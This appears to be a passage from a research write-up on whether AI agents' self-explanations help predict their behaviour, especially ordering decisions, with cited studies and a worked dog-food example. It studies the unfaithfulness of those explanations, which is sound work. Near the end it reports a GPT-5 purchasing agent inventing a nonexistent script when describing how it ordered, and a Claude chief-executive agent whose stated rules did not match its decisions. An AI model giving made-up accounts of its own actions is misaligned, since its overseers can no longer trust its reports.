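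*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the largest such comparison, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person in a few facts and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. In most of the data, the second question in each pair was a real record that differed in one or two facts. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

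normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. That is an improvement of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalized gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

The improvement depended on who was predicting. The last column here is calculated from the others.

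| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The better predictors improved less, even as a share of the improvement still possible for them. A stronger forecaster from late 2026 might improve even less.

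Explanations helped partly by making predictors less likely to expect changes that did not happen. Without explanations, predictors expected the model to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it did not, and explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Someone forecasting an agent's orders could make the same mistake by assuming that every new figure in the weekly report will change the order.

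Much of the benefit also did not require the model's own explanation. Replacing each explanation with one from a different model family that had given the same answer reduced the normalized gain for GPT-5 models only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost even less. The difference is statistically clear, so the models' own explanations do add something, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another family.

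All five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Some of these failures are not due to the explanations, since the predictors might have been wrong without them, and some models answer inconsistently.

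*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also found that explanations improved predictions, in this case on general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker predictor model and 0.15 for a stronger one, and human participants improved too. Some of the models' gain may come from being more willing to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 0.405 on one set of questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error.

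### When the behavior is unusual

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such benefit. They searched real user conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two quantities were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

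A predictor then read the original conversation and judged whether an edit would change the behavior. The researchers kept only clear cases, where the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Also seeing the model's own explanation did not help any of five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also used the results of earlier edits to train models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

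Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing its popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. An ordering agent could similarly always buy from the first supplier in its report and cite that supplier's reliability as its reason.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The task in that paper, judging a patient from eight facts, is routine, whereas Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for behavior that would surprise a reader. If ordering follows the same pattern, rationales would be most useful in ordinary weeks. The evidence for relying on them is weaker for strange orders, which are the ones a manager most wants explained.

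### Quantities leave more room than yes or no

An explanation can settle a yes-or-no question, but it may only narrow the range of likely order quantities without identifying one. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes this point about written summaries, where many outputs are also possible.

Andon Labs operates an AI agent that runs a café in Stockholm. The agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). This reason would help someone predict that the agent would order canned tomatoes instead of fresh ones, but not how much it would order.

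A study of orders should measure how far off each forecast is. The usual score is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between forecast and order in either direction. If the forecasts are 20 and 30 units and the orders are 25 and 28, the errors are 5 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 3.5 units.

### Three forecasts of the same order

An ordering study needs one more comparison than the question-answering studies, because an agent that orders every week leaves a long record. The same forecaster should predict each order three times:

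1. from the current week's report alone;
2. from the report plus the agent's past reports and orders;
3. from all of that plus its past rationales.

The drop in error from the first forecast to the second comes from adding the order history, and a regression on past orders could also provide that improvement. The further drop from the second forecast to the third comes from adding the rationales.

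Poor explanations can appear to help a lot if the baseline prediction is made without the model's earlier answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a test with this baseline, in which the predictor first saw only the new question. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest gain in its family on this test, although its explanations had added the least in the main test. It gave almost the same answer to every question, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer.

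The forecaster also must not accidentally see the order it is predicting. The rationale for that week usually contains the quantity, so the forecaster can use only earlier rationales. Later reports can reveal the quantity too. If the supply line grows from 30 to 60 units and nothing has arrived, the agent must have ordered 30.

A fourth forecast would test whether it matters that the rationales come from the agent itself. The researcher would have another model write a rationale for each past order and give the forecaster those instead of the agent's own. If the forecasts were equally accurate, the agent's rationales would be no more useful for predicting its orders than an outsider's guess at its policy.

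### Forecasting from past orders

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Claude Sonnet models part of a human participant's record from a 30-round newsvendor task, including orders, demand and profits. The models filled in the remaining rounds, so they were predicting people's orders rather than those of other agents.

They did so under three sets of instructions. The first told the model to copy the participant's behavior as closely as possible. The second told it to maximize profit, using the history as a reference, and the third also explained how to calculate the best order. The first set produced the most human-like orders, while the other two produced steadier and more profitable ones. A forecaster needs the first kind of instruction, because otherwise it may work out what the agent should order and miss the mistakes the agent reliably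 makes.

Feng and colleagues scored the continuations by comparing the distribution of the model's orders with that of the person's. The score is the largest difference, at any quantity, between the shares of their orders at or below that quantity. In a companion task about setting minimum prices in an auction, the score was about 0.62 when models played without a history and 0.31 when they copied one.

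The score does not show whether a forecast was right in a given round. If a person orders 100, 200, 100 and 200, and the model predicts 200, 100, 200 and 100, the two distributions are identical, so the distance is zero even though every forecast is off by 100 units. A company planning its warehouse space would need the error for each order.

People may also be harder to forecast than agents. When the models had no history to copy, their orders clustered tightly near the best quantity, and repeated runs correlated above 0.99. Past orders might predict such a steady agent's next order so well that its rationales could add little. Some agents in the Beer Games of Long and colleagues were less steady.

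### Five held-out weeks

Suppose an agent orders dog food for a pet shop. In each of its first 20 weeks, it writes, "I top up to 90 bags, counting those on order. If the supplier warns of a delay, I top up to 120." The supplier gives no warnings during those 20 weeks. A researcher then picks five later weeks, two of them with warnings, and has a forecaster predict each order separately.

Given only the week's report, the forecaster predicts an order of 20 bags, the shop's average weekly sales, and adds 10 if there is a warning. The past orders show that the target is 90, so the second forecast is 90 minus the bags in stock and on order, plus 10 if there is a warning. The third forecast follows the rationale.

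| Week | In stock and on order | Delay warning | Forecast from report | With past orders | With rationales | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 66 | No | 20 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 26 | 58 | No | 20 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 31 | 61 | Yes | 30 | 39 | 59 | 56 |
| 35 | 78 | No | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 39 | 70 | Yes | 30 | 30 | 50 | 51 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | | **14.0** | **8.2** | **1.4** | |

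The rationales cut the error from 8.2 bags to 1.4, and the whole improvement comes from the two weeks with warnings. In the other three weeks the last two forecasts are identical, because the past orders were already enough to infer the target of 90. A researcher who tested only weeks without warnings would find that the rationales did not improve the forecasts.

Suppose a second agent has the same history and writes the same sentences but ignores delay warnings. It orders 28 bags in week 31, 21 in week 39, and the same as the first agent in the other weeks. The forecast from past orders has an error of 4.6, and adding the rationales raises it to 12.6. The forecaster could not have known from the first 20 weeks that adding the rationales would increase the error, because both agents did exactly what they said they would in those weeks.

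If either agent had written only "I am balancing the risk of running out against the cost of storage", the forecaster would have had no reason to change any forecast, and the error would have stayed at 8.2 for the first agent and 4.6 for the second. A rationale this vague doesn't make the forecasts worse, but it wastes the time of the manager who reads it.

A real study would need far more than five weeks, with many of each kind, and several runs of the agent. It should also report results for the weeks with warnings separately, since they would barely affect an average over a mostly uneventful year.

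The closest evidence from real ordering agents comes from Bansal and colleagues' wholesale simulation. GPT-6 Astra seldom raised its orders when it wrote in its notes that it needed more stock, so predicting larger orders from those notes would usually have been wrong.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Related studies compare what models say they value with what they choose. These studies show how much the way of asking can affect the match, although a preference such as honesty over privacy doesn't imply any particular order quantity.

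*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values. It measured stated preferences by asking the models to compare pairs of values in the abstract, and revealed preferences by giving them 3,000 dilemmas in which each option favored different values. It then ranked the values both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

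When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, even though its choices in the dilemmas were the same. The rankings excluded neutral answers, which removed comparisons where the model gave no clear preference. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below, because too few clear choices remained to give a stable ranking.

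An ordering agent always has to choose a quantity, even if it is zero, but its rationale doesn't have to state a fixed rule. If the prompt demands a rule every week, the agent may invent one on the spot, and mismatches between its stated rules and its orders would then partly reflect the prompt. Letting the agent write "I have no fixed rule for delays" might produce fewer but more reliable rules. A study that allowed this would have to report how often the agent did so.

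Reminding a model of its stated preferences did not reliably help either. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, a few models matched their rankings better, but many matched them less well, including all the Claude models. Pasting an agent's stated ordering rule into its prompt may therefore not make the agent follow it.

### Rules and procedures in real shops

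Businesses that let agents buy and sell real goods have published some informal evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a purchasing agent, running on GPT-5, that told a staff member it ordered from Amazon using a script that filled the cart and stopped before payment. When pressed, the agent gave the script's name and listed its inputs. No such script existed, so a reader who took the detail as a sign of accuracy would have been misled, although the detail did make the account possible to check.

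Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) contains a clearer case of a stated policy that did not predict later decisions. The company let a Claude agent run a small shop in its offices, then added a second agent as chief executive to put more pressure on the first to perform and to curb its discounts and giveaways. The chief executive announced that it would have to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin below 50%.

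The chief executive then rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gives up the whole sale. Someone who had read only the rules would probably have expected it to refuse most requests. Predicting "approve" every time, based on a sample of its past decisions, would have been right about eight times out of nine.

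These decisions concerned refunds and credits, not order quantities, and some approved requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic does not report how often prices fell below the 50% margin, so the chief executive may have followed its one numerical rule.
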